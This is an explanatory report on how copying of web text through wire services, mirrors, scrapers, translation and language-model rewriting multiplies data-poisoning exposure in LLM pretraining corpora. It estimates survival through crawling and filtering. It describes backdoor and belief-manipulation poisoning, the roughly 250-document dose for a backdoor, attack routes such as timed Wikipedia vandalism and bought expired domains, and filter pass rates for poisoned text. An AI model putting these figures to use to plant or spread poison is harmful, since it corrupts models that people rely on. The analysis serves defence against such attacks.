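# How syndication and mirroring multiply poisoned text in pretraining data

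## From web page to training data: the terms and the quantity to be estimated

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing called the pretraining corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. One article may appear on dozens of sites as other outlets reprint it, mirrors copy whole pages, and software translates or rewords it. This copying matters most when someone wrote the article to change how models behave, because each copy that reaches the corpus gives a model another chance to learn from it.

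A model can see a text that appears on fifty websites far more or far fewer than fifty times during training. Crawlers miss some pages and return to others, filters discard most of the web, and developers remove duplicates and then train on some of the remaining texts several times.

### The corpus and its main source

Developers measure a corpus in documents and in tokens. A document is usually the text of one web page as a crawler found it on one day. A token is the unit of text that a model processes and predicts, either a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists a pool of 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens, or about 930 tokens per document. The corpus behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) was larger, at 20.7 trillion tokens, which is far too much text for people to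 read before training begins.

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Each dated release is called a snapshot. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. The same page can appear in many snapshots.

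### The steps from live page to training

The first step is crawling. Common Crawl's software requests pages, obeys the robots.txt files in which site owners tell crawlers what to leave alone, and gives priority to addresses near the centre of the web's network of links. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.16 billion pages, of which 668 million were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so about 69% were return visits. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a note on coverage that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. A news article that stays the same after its first day may therefore appear in several snapshots, in one, or in none.

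Taking down a live page does not remove copies that have already been captured. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about Wikipedia. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the vandalised version stays in the dataset.

Text extraction software then takes the raw capture, an HTML file, and tries to keep the main text and drop the menus, advertisements and footers. Some of this surrounding material remains, and it differs between sites, so two copies of the same story can produce different extracted text.

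Filtering then removes what the developers do not want to train on. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. It applied blocklists of web addresses, limits on length and on the proportion of symbols, tests for spam and internal repetition, and a check that the text was in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages, reduced them to 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original number. That average includes spam and non-English text as well as journalism, so it is a poor guide to how likely a well-written English article is to survive.

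The last step is sampling, in which developers decide how often the model sees each surviving document. Upsampling means showing chosen documents more often than they occur in the corpus. The Olmo 3 team capped web text at seven showings, and its illustrative schedule drops the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and shows the top 5% seven times. The average number of showings also varies widely by source. The final mix contains 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from a pool of 34.1 billion, an average of about 4.5 showings. It contains only 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks from a pool of 3.69 billion, an average of about 0.7.

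Other developers run the same steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed exact copies before filtering, and that removal alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

### Poisoned text and its two main aims

Poisoned text is text that someone places where it may enter training data, aiming to change how a model behaves or what it asserts. Research on it deals mostly with two kinds of change.

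A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produced gibberish. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

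Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim, brand or government in ordinary answers, without any trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that always recommends HP printers over Epson ones, whoever asks.

Syndication probably helps the second aim more than the first, because an editor may well reprint a plausible article about printers or a war but has no reason to reprint a page of gibberish. A mirror that copies pages automatically will copy both.

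### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Copies differ in how much of the original wording they keep, which determines both whether deduplication removes them and what the model learns from those that remain. For example, an original article might contain the sentence "The Arden bridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports."

- An exact duplicate is identical, character for character or token for token: "The Arden bridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports."
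- A near-duplicate shares most of the wording: "The Arden bridge closed Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports, officials said."
- A semantic duplicate gives the same information in other words or another language: "Traffic has been unable to cross at Arden since the start of the week, when an inspection turned up fractures in a pair of the bridge's pillars."

A single address can produce more than one of these. Li and colleagues found that their crawl data contained some pages several times, with small updates or format changes between visits. The versions differed just enough to escape the matching step that removes near-duplicates. A page with a changing sidebar can therefore produce near-duplicates of itself without being mirrored.

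### Exposures and the two multipliers

An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on a copy of the text. Suppose a text exists in several copies, counting the original as one of them, and number the copies with i. Three quantities describe each copy:

- aᵢ is the expected number of times the crawler captures it, across all the snapshots that the developers use. For an obscure mirror this may be less than one.
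- rᵢ is the fraction of those captures that remain after filtering and deduplication.
- uᵢ is the number of times the model sees each capture that remains. It is zero if the developers drop the document at the sampling step.

The expected number of exposures to the text in all its copies is then

E = Σ aᵢ × rᵢ × uᵢ

The closest published model is in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which concerns comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. The paper multiplies the probability that a page accepts comments (3.4%), the probability that the comment survives text extraction (71.9%) and the probability that the page then survives filtering (5.5%) to get a 0.13% probability of inclusion. Each probability is conditional on the step before it. The model stops at inclusion, so it leaves out repeat captures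 and repeat showings, which aᵢ and uᵢ are meant to count.

Exposures to different copies need not teach the same amount. A fourth quantity, vᵢ, is what an exposure to copy i teaches compared with an exposure to an exact duplicate of the original, which has a value of 1. The effect-weighted exposure is

W = Σ aᵢ × rᵢ × uᵢ × vᵢ

Evidence on vᵢ comes mostly from studies of memorisation. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) describes work at Imperial College London in which copies with 10% of their text altered kept 60–80% of an exact copy's effect on what the model memorised. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), which reports an earlier experiment by the same group, found that copies with roughly a third of their tokens replaced still had some effect. However, memorising a string is different from coming to favour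 a claim, and vᵢ depends on what the attacker wants. Some developers have a model rewrite passages to produce extra training text. When Graf and colleagues did this with poisoned passages, about two-thirds of the belief-manipulation claims survived, but the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks.

The exposure multiplier is E divided by the number of exposures the original alone would have had. The effect multiplier is W divided by the same number, because the original has a vᵢ of 1.

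An invented case shows the arithmetic. An article appears on a news site, and four copies follow: a licensed reprint with identical text, a mirror whose added boilerplate gets it past the matching step, a reworded version, and a German translation that an English-only filter discards. Without the copies, the crawler captures the original four times, deduplication keeps one capture of the four, and the model sees it twice. That is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 exposures. With the copies, the numbers are these:

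| Copy | aᵢ | rᵢ | uᵢ | Exposures | vᵢ | Weighted exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1/8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identical reprint | 4 | 1/8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mirror with boilerplate | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reworded version | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| German translation | 3 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 5 | | 3.5 |

The text is now on five sites, and the crawler has fetched it fifteen times. Its exposure multiplier is 5 / 2 = 2.5, and its effect multiplier is 3.5 / 2 = 1.75.

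The identical reprint adds nothing to either figure. The original and the reprint together supply eight identical captures. Deduplication keeps one, and each copy is credited with half of it. Without the reprint, the original's rᵢ would be 1/4 and the total would still be 5. An analyst who measured rᵢ for the original alone and applied the same 1/4 to the reprint would count 7 exposures and report a multiplier of 3.5.

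So rᵢ depends on which other copies exist, and the terms of the sum are not independent. The Olmo 3 team kept the document with the latest crawl date from each group of near-duplicates, so a mirror crawled later can replace the original, with a different quality score and therefore a different uᵢ. If exact deduplication runs before the blocklist, the one copy it keeps may be on a blocked site, and the text is then removed from the corpus even though acceptable copies existed.

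A multiplier is also only a ratio, so it can stay nearly the same while the number of exposures rises sharply. If the developers in the invented case skipped deduplication and kept every English capture, the model would train on the text 22 times instead of 5. But the original alone would have had 8 exposures instead of 2, so the exposure multiplier would rise only from 2.5 to 2.75. Anyone judging the danger therefore needs E as well as the multiplier. W also doesn't predict the effect, because it adds up exposures as though the twentieth had as much effect as the first.

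### Share of the corpus and count of documents

Researchers state the dose of poison either as a share of training tokens or as a number of documents. Zhang and colleagues used a share, usually 0.1%, and so did Graf and colleagues, who call it the token poison rate. Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. With 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, they installed a backdoor in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's.

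For a text of L tokens in a training run of T tokens, a count of E converts to a share of E × L / T. But the two measures respond differently to changes in the corpus. Doubling the clean text halves the share but doesn't change the count. If deduplication discards three-quarters of a corpus and the poisoned document had no copies, its share roughly quadruples while its count stays at one.

How much copying can matter depends on whether the effect of poisoning is governed by the poisoned share of training tokens or by the number of exposures. If the threshold is 0.1% of a run of 20.7 trillion tokens, it amounts to 20.7 billion tokens, or about 22 million documents of average length, far more than a handful of articles multiplied tenfold. If 250 exposures are enough whatever the size of the corpus, a tenfold multiplier reaches that number with 25 articles that would otherwise have had one exposure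 each. However, Souly and colleagues built each of their documents from different text around a shared trigger, so their result does not establish whether 250 exposures to a few repeated articles would have the same effect.

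## How one text becomes many pages

Calculating exposures means summing over every copy of a text, so the first step is to count the copies. Most texts have no copies. Most of the rest have only a few, but a small number have more than a hundred, so an average describes very few articles. The count also depends on how the text is copied. A newspaper that subscribes to a news agency, a programmer who pastes in a file and a site owner who switches on a translation plug-in copy different things and change them in different ways.

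### Wire services and shared newsrooms

News agencies such as the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) write stories and send them to subscribing outlets, which may publish them in full. Syndicates sell columns in the same way, and newspaper groups share articles among their own papers. Outlets may also run a text because a government tells them to, as with scripted news in China.

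A syndicated story can change at several points before publication. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in American newspapers of the last century. Agency staff edited a story, a regional bureau might edit it again, and the local paper cut it to fit the page and wrote its own headline. A web outlet can also add a local opening above the agency's text, and it surrounds the story with its own menus and links.

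The largest count of reprints comes from *Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the same group. It covers 138 million front-page articles that US local papers printed between 1878 and 1977. A neural network grouped the versions of each story, which left 99 million distinct articles. About 2.7 million of these were wire stories that had appeared more than three times, and they accounted for 32 million printings, or about 12 each. So under 3% of the distinct articles made up 23% of all the articles printed. Some wire stories ran more than a hundred times. The 9,530 stories that mentioned Dwight Eisenhower averaged 33.7 printings.

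The average of 12 is too high for wire stories in general because it leaves out stories with three reprints or fewer. The 2022 study avoids this problem because its annotators checked every front-page article from the chosen days by hand. Its test set, from three days in 1930 and 1974, holds 14,211 articles. Of these, 8,046 appeared once and the other 6,165 were versions of 1,236 stories, about five each, so 87% of the distinct articles had no copy.

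For the web, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, took a random sample of 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. The sample came from CC-News, Common Crawl's collection of news pages. Their program compared the sequences of five consecutive words in each pair of articles, and linked two articles from different outlets if they had about 60% or more of those sequences in common. It linked 18.9% of the articles to at least one copy, in groups of these sizes:

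| Outlets in the group | Groups | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,550 | 62% |
| 3–5 | 3,858 | 32% |
| 6–10 | 670 | 5% |
| 11–50 | 165 | 1% |

These figures are low because the sample holds only about 28% of the collection. If an article in the sample had one copy elsewhere in CC-News, there was about a 28% chance that the sample included that copy. If every copied article had exactly one copy, the true share would be about 67%. If copied articles usually had many copies, it would be close to 18.9%. The groups are also smaller in the sample than in the full collection, since a story carried by ten outlets would contribute only about three articles.

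Metales and colleagues labelled 150 linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant and found that 27 were false links, sharing only boilerplate such as login pages. The other 123 were 52 pairs of agency stories, 40 articles shared within one media group, 22 pieces of other syndicated content, 8 press releases and 1 article republished by an aggregator. Shared ownership was therefore nearly as common a reason for copying as news agencies.

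The web reprints that the program found were nearly verbatim, with a typical overlap of 95% in groups of three or more. However, the program looks for similar wording, so it finds mostly close copies. In the printed newspapers, two versions of one story shared on average only 23% of their five-word sequences, partly because editors had cut them and partly because the scanning software had misread letters.

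### How fast news spreads, and how much of it is copied

For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2019), Cagé, Hervé and Viaud collected everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013, about 2.55 million documents. They grouped documents about the same event and timed how long a second outlet took to cover it, whether or not its article was a copy. The mean was 169 minutes, but half of the events reached a second outlet within 22 minutes, a quarter within about four minutes and a tenth within six seconds. When a news agency had the story first, the median was 11 minutes, and some outlets posted AFP text automatically.

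Cagé and colleagues measured copying by searching each document for passages of at least 100 characters that had appeared in an earlier document on the same event. The median document was only 14% original. The distribution peaked at both ends, with 17% of documents containing almost nothing new and 22% containing nothing copied.

On average, 3.3 later documents from other outlets reused text from a given document, but most documents were never copied. When other outlets did copy a document, they took about 24% of it. For the first document on an event, an average of 60% of the text reappeared elsewhere. A poisoned article published in the middle of a busy news day may therefore pass on a few paragraphs, and its claim spreads only if one of them contains it.

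Even these averages are too high for news as a whole. They cover only the third of documents that the researchers could assign to an event, and an event had to have more than ten documents from at least two outlets. Most of the rest were stories in local papers on local affairs that nobody else covered.

### Press releases

A company can pay a distribution service to send a press release to newsrooms and websites. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) draws on up to 537,413 English-language releases that three of these services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Newswire, put out between January 2022 and September 2024. The services offer some editorial support but mainly distribute releases.

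Press releases let the author of a text pay for its circulation, which makes them an obvious route for belief manipulation. A site may post the full text of a release within its own page, while a reporter may keep two paragraphs and add a quotation. Press releases made up only 8 of the 123 genuine pairs in the CC-News sample, but this doesn't show how many copies a typical release gets, because releases can also appear on sites that are not news outlets.

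### Scrapers and aggregators

Aggregators gather articles from other sites, sometimes under an agreement, while scrapers take them without one. Software usually does the copying, so a copy can appear within minutes of publication. Copies tend to keep the headline and wording but may drop the byline, and some sites cut the article short. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, republishes material this way on a large scale.

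Little research has measured this route. Only one of the 123 pairs involved an aggregator, which suggests that the route is rare among the outlets in CC-News, but a collection of news outlets may leave out many scraper sites. Cagé and colleagues excluded aggregators, but they found that established outlets also take text from competitors. Even with agency material excluded, the average document took 16% of its text from other outlets, and only 3.4% of documents named the competitor that they had copied.

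*Infini-News* (2026), a searchable index of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, should now make better numbers possible. It deliberately keeps duplicates, so researchers can follow one passage across outlets and identify sites that only republish.

### Mirrors of encyclopedias and forums

Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to republish its articles as long as they give credit. Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, compared 4.2 million English Wikipedia articles with 591 million pages, a tenth of Common Crawl. They found reused text on 4,898 websites, almost all of which carried advertisements. In nearly every case, the reused text made up more than 90% of the page's main content. These mirrors keep the article's wording but replace the site text around it, and 94% of the pages omit the word "Wikipedia", which removes the sign of where the text came from.

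The study found 1.6 million cases of reuse, but each case is a pair of matching passages, and one page can match passages in many Wikipedia articles. The cases come from only about 15,000 pages. That page count is an underestimate, because the search covered a tenth of the crawl and, in the researchers' test, missed about a third of the reuse that a full comparison would have found. Alshomary and colleagues do not report how many mirrors carry a typical article.

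Other sites also republish forum posts, such as answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that publishes under a licence similar to Wikipedia's. A mirror that uses periodic data releases can lag weeks behind the live site, while one that scrapes pages directly can be almost current.

### Code repositories

Programmers copy code mainly by forking, which duplicates an entire project, and by copying single files from one project into another. People usually fork a project to modify it, but many forks stay almost identical to the original.

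*Beyond Dependencies* (2024) measures how often individual files are copied between projects. It merges forks with their originals, which leaves 108 million projects, and then looks for identical files across them. Of 15.7 billion distinct files, counting each version separately, 6.9% appear in more than one project. Those files have 23.9 billion copies in total, or about 22 each (the figure in the paper's text is 24).

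Code was copied more slowly than news, and the rate varied by programming language. Within two years of being written, 18.5% of Perl files and 15.2% of C files had been reused, compared with 6.4% for Python and 5.5% for JavaScript. The paper suggests that good package managers reduce the need to copy by letting a project use other people's code without pasting it in.

Files from obscure projects also spread, but less. Projects with no stars (endorsements from GitHub users) and fewer than ten recorded changes made up 62% of all projects and supplied 18% of reused files.

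These counts omit forks and copies with even one changed character, so the total amount of copied code is larger. But about a fifth of the files in one large sample were images, archives and other binary files, which developers would not normally use to train a text model.

### Machine translation

A site owner can install a plug-in that offers every page in dozens of languages, and a publisher funded by advertising can translate a whole site at almost no cost. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied sentences from 32 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between December 2017 and February 2020, in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They sorted sentences with the same meaning into 2.2 billion groups, covering 90 languages.

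Only 9.4% of the distinct English sentences had a translation anywhere in the data, compared with 17.5% of the French ones. Among the groups of sentences that were translations of each other, 62.5% covered two languages and 3.2% covered eight or more. The large groups were also the worst translated, which is the main reason Thompson and colleagues attribute them to machine translation.

Sentences classed as conversation and opinion were more common in mass-translated text, rising from 22.5% of English sentences in the two-language groups to 40.1% in the largest, while news fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. The researchers looked up a sample of the conversation and opinion sentences and found that most came from shallow advice articles, apparently written in English to attract advertising.

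Short stock sentences can match by chance, so a sentence can have a translation even if its page does not. The data also predates current language models, which translate better and are widely available, so the share of translated text may well be higher now.

Journalists also translate articles and rework them. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,037 English-language articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles the agency received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. It reports reuse in 52% of the Slovenian articles and 1.6% of the foreign ones. Those figures appear to include matches where the Slovenian article came first. Without them, the paper's counts give 37% and 0.9%. Only 4.4% of the matches paired a single sentence with another single sentence. In the rest, the journalists had probably merged, split or summarised what they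 read, although the method can't reliably tell a paraphrase from a different statement about the same subject.

The two percentages describe the same copying, one for the newsrooms that reuse articles and the other for the foreign sources that supply them. A newsroom can rely heavily on foreign copy even when almost all foreign articles go unused.

### Rewriting by language models

A site owner can also give an article to a language model, ask for a new version and publish it under a new headline and byline. Metales and colleagues tried this with 200 news articles and three models, telling each model to keep every fact, name and number. The rewritten copies shared a median of 4–6% of their five-word sequences with the originals. Reprints missing the credit, first line and last 30% of the text shared 81%.

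A rewritten copy can preserve a false claim in full while keeping hardly any of the wording. How often this happens on the web is much less clear. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year before, and was finding another 300–500 a month. These sites must publish a substantial amount of AI-written text, fail to disclose it clearly and look as though people wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the company's tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that nobody checks the articles properly, and lists sites in 16 languages.

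Such sites tend to publish dozens of articles a day. If each site published 24, the total would be about 72,000 a day, ten times what the French outlets produced in 2013. But NewsGuard doesn't count how many of the articles rework somebody else's reporting, and some are made up. One site in its collection, CitizenWatchReport, invented a story that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then spread it.

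Professional newsrooms use the same tools. *Developing Story* (2024) matched people's conversations with a chatbot to articles that news agencies later published, and found that the agencies had done little to check the model's text first.

### Why copies outlast a correction

When a publisher corrects an article, it changes only its own page. A news agency can send the correction to its subscribers, but a scraper or a site that translates articles may never fetch the page again. The publisher often can't find these copies to complain about them, since few name their source and a search for a distinctive sentence will miss a reworded version. The correction would have to spread by the same routes as the error, and other sites may have less reason to copy it.

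Outdated copies can build up in large numbers in code datasets. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a training dataset of almost 600 million code samples. Newer versions existed for 17% of the samples, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. About 17 million samples, or 3% of the dataset, therefore contained a bug that a programmer had already fixed. Even the cleaned and deduplicated edition contained files affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. A flaw inserted deliberately would persist in the same way as these accidental ones.

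Snapshots can also keep vandalism that Wikipedia's editors have since reverted. Of the edits that English Wikipedia's editors eventually revert, they undo about half within five minutes and 90% within a day. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have placed malicious changes in 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to stop anyone from reaching such numbers.

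They recommended that Wikipedia delay each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' reversions before releasing it. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots.

Carlini and colleagues also examined image collections that distribute only a list of web addresses, leaving each user to download the files. Whoever buys a lapsed domain on the list controls what later users receive from it. In 2023, $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of either of two large collections. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since added a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes.

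The drawback of that protection is that harmless changes also break the match. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million were unchanged. Developers of text corpora face the same choice between a stored snapshot, which keeps errors that the live page has since corrected, and a fresh download, which brings in the corrections along with any later tampering.

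### The routes compared

For the routes with reliable counts, the typical number of copies is zero. The table shows this figure separately from the number of copies for texts that have been copied at least once.

| Route | Texts with no copy | Copies of the rest | Kind of duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire services, syndication and shared ownership | At most 81% of sampled web news; 87% of front-page stories in the hand-checked newspapers | Usually 1–4 in the web sample; over 100 for a few printed stories | Near; exact if posted automatically |
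| Press releases | No count | No count | Exact or near |
| Scrapers and aggregators | No count | No count | Exact or near, sometimes only part of the text |
| Mirrors of encyclopedias and forums | No count | No count per article; about 15,000 pages in a tenth of Common Crawl | Near, because the site text differs |
| Code repositories, excluding forks | 93% of files | About 22 on average | Exact; near if edited |
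| Machine translation | 91% of English sentences | One other language in most cases; seven or more in 3% | Semantic |
| Rewriting by language models | No count | No count | Semantic |

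## Which copies reach the corpus: crawling, text extraction and filtering

Copies of the same article can fare very differently in crawling, text extraction and filtering because the sites hosting them differ in prominence, in what they let crawlers fetch and in what they put around the text.

### How the crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl selects the addresses for each snapshot from a large database. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, described the procedure in reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from the previous crawl, a small preliminary crawl and sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. The database limits how many addresses each site can have, based on how central the site is in the web's network of links. The software deletes any address it has not come across for 13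 months.

To choose pages for a snapshot, the software gives each address a score:

- It starts from the page's ranking.
- It adds a little for every day since the last visit, and more if it has never fetched the page.
- It subtracts a little for every day since it last came across the address, and a further amount if the page was missing or unchanged on the last visit.

The crawler then takes the highest-scoring addresses from each site, up to a second limit. A few pages rank so highly that they enter almost every snapshot. Most others drop in rank after a visit and rise again as the days pass, so the same page can appear in snapshots months apart.

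A reprint on a major newspaper's site therefore has a good chance of being captured several times. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive generally holds a subset of a site's pages, so it will probably include only some of the articles from a mirror with ten thousand copies.

### What keeps a page out of the crawl

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for text that some site owners deliberately serve to AI crawlers to waste their time or spoil their data. They found eight sites through addresses posted on Reddit and searched for them in Common Crawl's snapshots from the first half of 2026. The archive contained such text from three of the sites, 564 distinct documents in all. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only a "too many requests" error, and one built its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl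 stored the page without it. Another had served ordinary blog pages, and the last was not in the archive.

Crawls often miss text that a page loads with JavaScript. Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server sends without running the scripts in it, so it does not capture articles or comment threads that load this way. Some other crawlers do run the scripts.

A crawl can miss most of the advertising on a page. Graf and colleagues examined about 1.06 million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, looking for advertisements that automated exchanges place without the site owner's approval. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most slots filled, but three-quarters of them held a separate embedded page whose text the crawler could not read. About 6% put text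 into the main page, all of it either Google's automatic topic links or stray code. Buying advertisements therefore does not look like a workable way to poison a corpus.

### Text extraction

Extraction programs differ in what they count as a page's main text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used programs on the same crawled pages, then filtered and deduplicated each program's output in the same way. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, 61% survived with only one.

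Most of this difference must come from the extracted text, which passes the filters in one version and fails in another. Deduplication could explain a small part, since one run may keep the newspaper's copy of a story and another the mirror's. That part is small because the amount of text fell by only 7–8% when the team combined the three results and removed near-duplicates again.

The large open corpora DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC each use a different one of these programs, so a copy missing from one corpus may be present in another made from the same snapshots. The effect also varies by site. On about 27% of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single program accounted for 60% or more of those pages, so a mirror's page template may determine whether many of its copies are kept or lost together.

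### Language filters, blocklists and quality filters

The English filter for *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, removed 62% of the web pages by size. Translated copies that such a filter discards may still enter a multilingual corpus.

Blocklists filter pages by address, so they can remove an original and leave its copies. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist that excluded Wikipedia, the research archive arXiv and other well-regarded sources, because the developers expected to combine their web data with separate collections of that material. This block misses Wikipedia mirrors, which have different addresses.

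Quality filters apply simple rules, a trained classifier or both. The rules for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reject heavily repetitive documents and any with fewer than 50 words, which would exclude a scraper's page that carries only a headline and an opening sentence. Of the original 248.4 billion documents, 23.6 billion remained after this stage. The quality filters removed about 11 billion, or 32% of the documents that reached them, and earlier steps accounted for the other removals.

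### The fate of a poisoned comment

Graf and colleagues estimated the 0.13% inclusion probability for poisoned comments in an analysis they call HalfLife. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot for comments. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments they found with poisoned ones in their own stored copies of the pages. The poisoned comments were questions with answers, averaging about 38 words. They then applied the extraction program and filters used to build the Olmo 3 corpus.

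The table shows what would happen if someone tried to place a comment on 100,000 pages chosen at random from the crawl.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the blocklist and rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
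| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three steps together give the 5.5% chance of passing the filters. In their experiments, Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. Getting that many into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts.

Deduplication of whole documents removed nothing more, as expected, because each comment was on a page with different content. This result provides little evidence about how deduplication would affect a mirrored article, where most of the document repeats.

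The filters test the whole page, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned ones. The team also had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not improve significantly.

The 0.13% may be too high for a real attack because it assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments. In a separate count, the same team found that only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would reach about 0.03%. Server-side spam protection, which the team could not detect in the stored pages, would lower the figure further. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and other developers' filters give very different results.

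### Whole articles

A mirrored article is already on its page, so the 3.4% does not apply to it. A fairer comparison is with a successfully posted comment, which has about a 4% chance (71.9% × 5.5%) of reaching the corpus once the crawler has captured the page.

A poisoned article should usually survive extraction and filtering better than a poisoned comment. It is the main text of its page, which extraction programs are designed to keep, and the filters test the article itself instead of an unrelated page with a few poisoned lines near the bottom. However, the mirror's address may be on a blocklist, and deduplication is much better suited to finding a repeated article than a repeated comment.

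Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often whole pages survive filtering. They ran three sets of text through reconstructions of the pipelines behind three open corpora: 1,904 unfiltered captures from six 2026 snapshots, 2,000 pages of genuine technical documentation, and 968 text documents from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies websites with fluent but faulty text for AI crawlers.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
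|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered captures | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |

Only 28% of the unfiltered captures were in English. Of those, roughly a third passed FineWeb's filters and about half passed C4's. DCLM-Baseline's filters are far stricter. Their pass rate was only 1.2% even for pages already in FineWeb, and 0.2%, or about four pages, for unfiltered captures.

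None of these tests measured news separately. A well-edited English article probably passes the filters more often than the average English page, but that isn't a safe assumption, because documentation had a 55% chance of passing in one pipeline and almost none in another. For a copied English news article that the crawler captured, a reasonable starting guess is a one-third to one-half chance of passing filters like those of FineWeb and C4, before deduplication against other copies.

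The filters do not test whether a text is true. Annotators found errors in 70% of a sample of Poison Fountain's text documents, yet these documents passed two of the three pipelines more often than the unfiltered captures did, mainly because they were in English. Code passes even more easily. A public code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, although two-thirds of the sampled Poison Fountain code had faults. Filtering therefore removes very little copied code, and the weight of that code in the corpus depends mostly on deduplication.

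One check suggests that these reconstructions are realistic. A site running Nepenthes, software that traps crawlers in endless meaningless generated pages, had 36 pages in two of the 2025 snapshots behind FineWeb. The reconstructed filters kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived. The team searched the released corpus for those two snapshots and found one. A single page is thin evidence, but it shows that a document from a live site reached a published training corpus.

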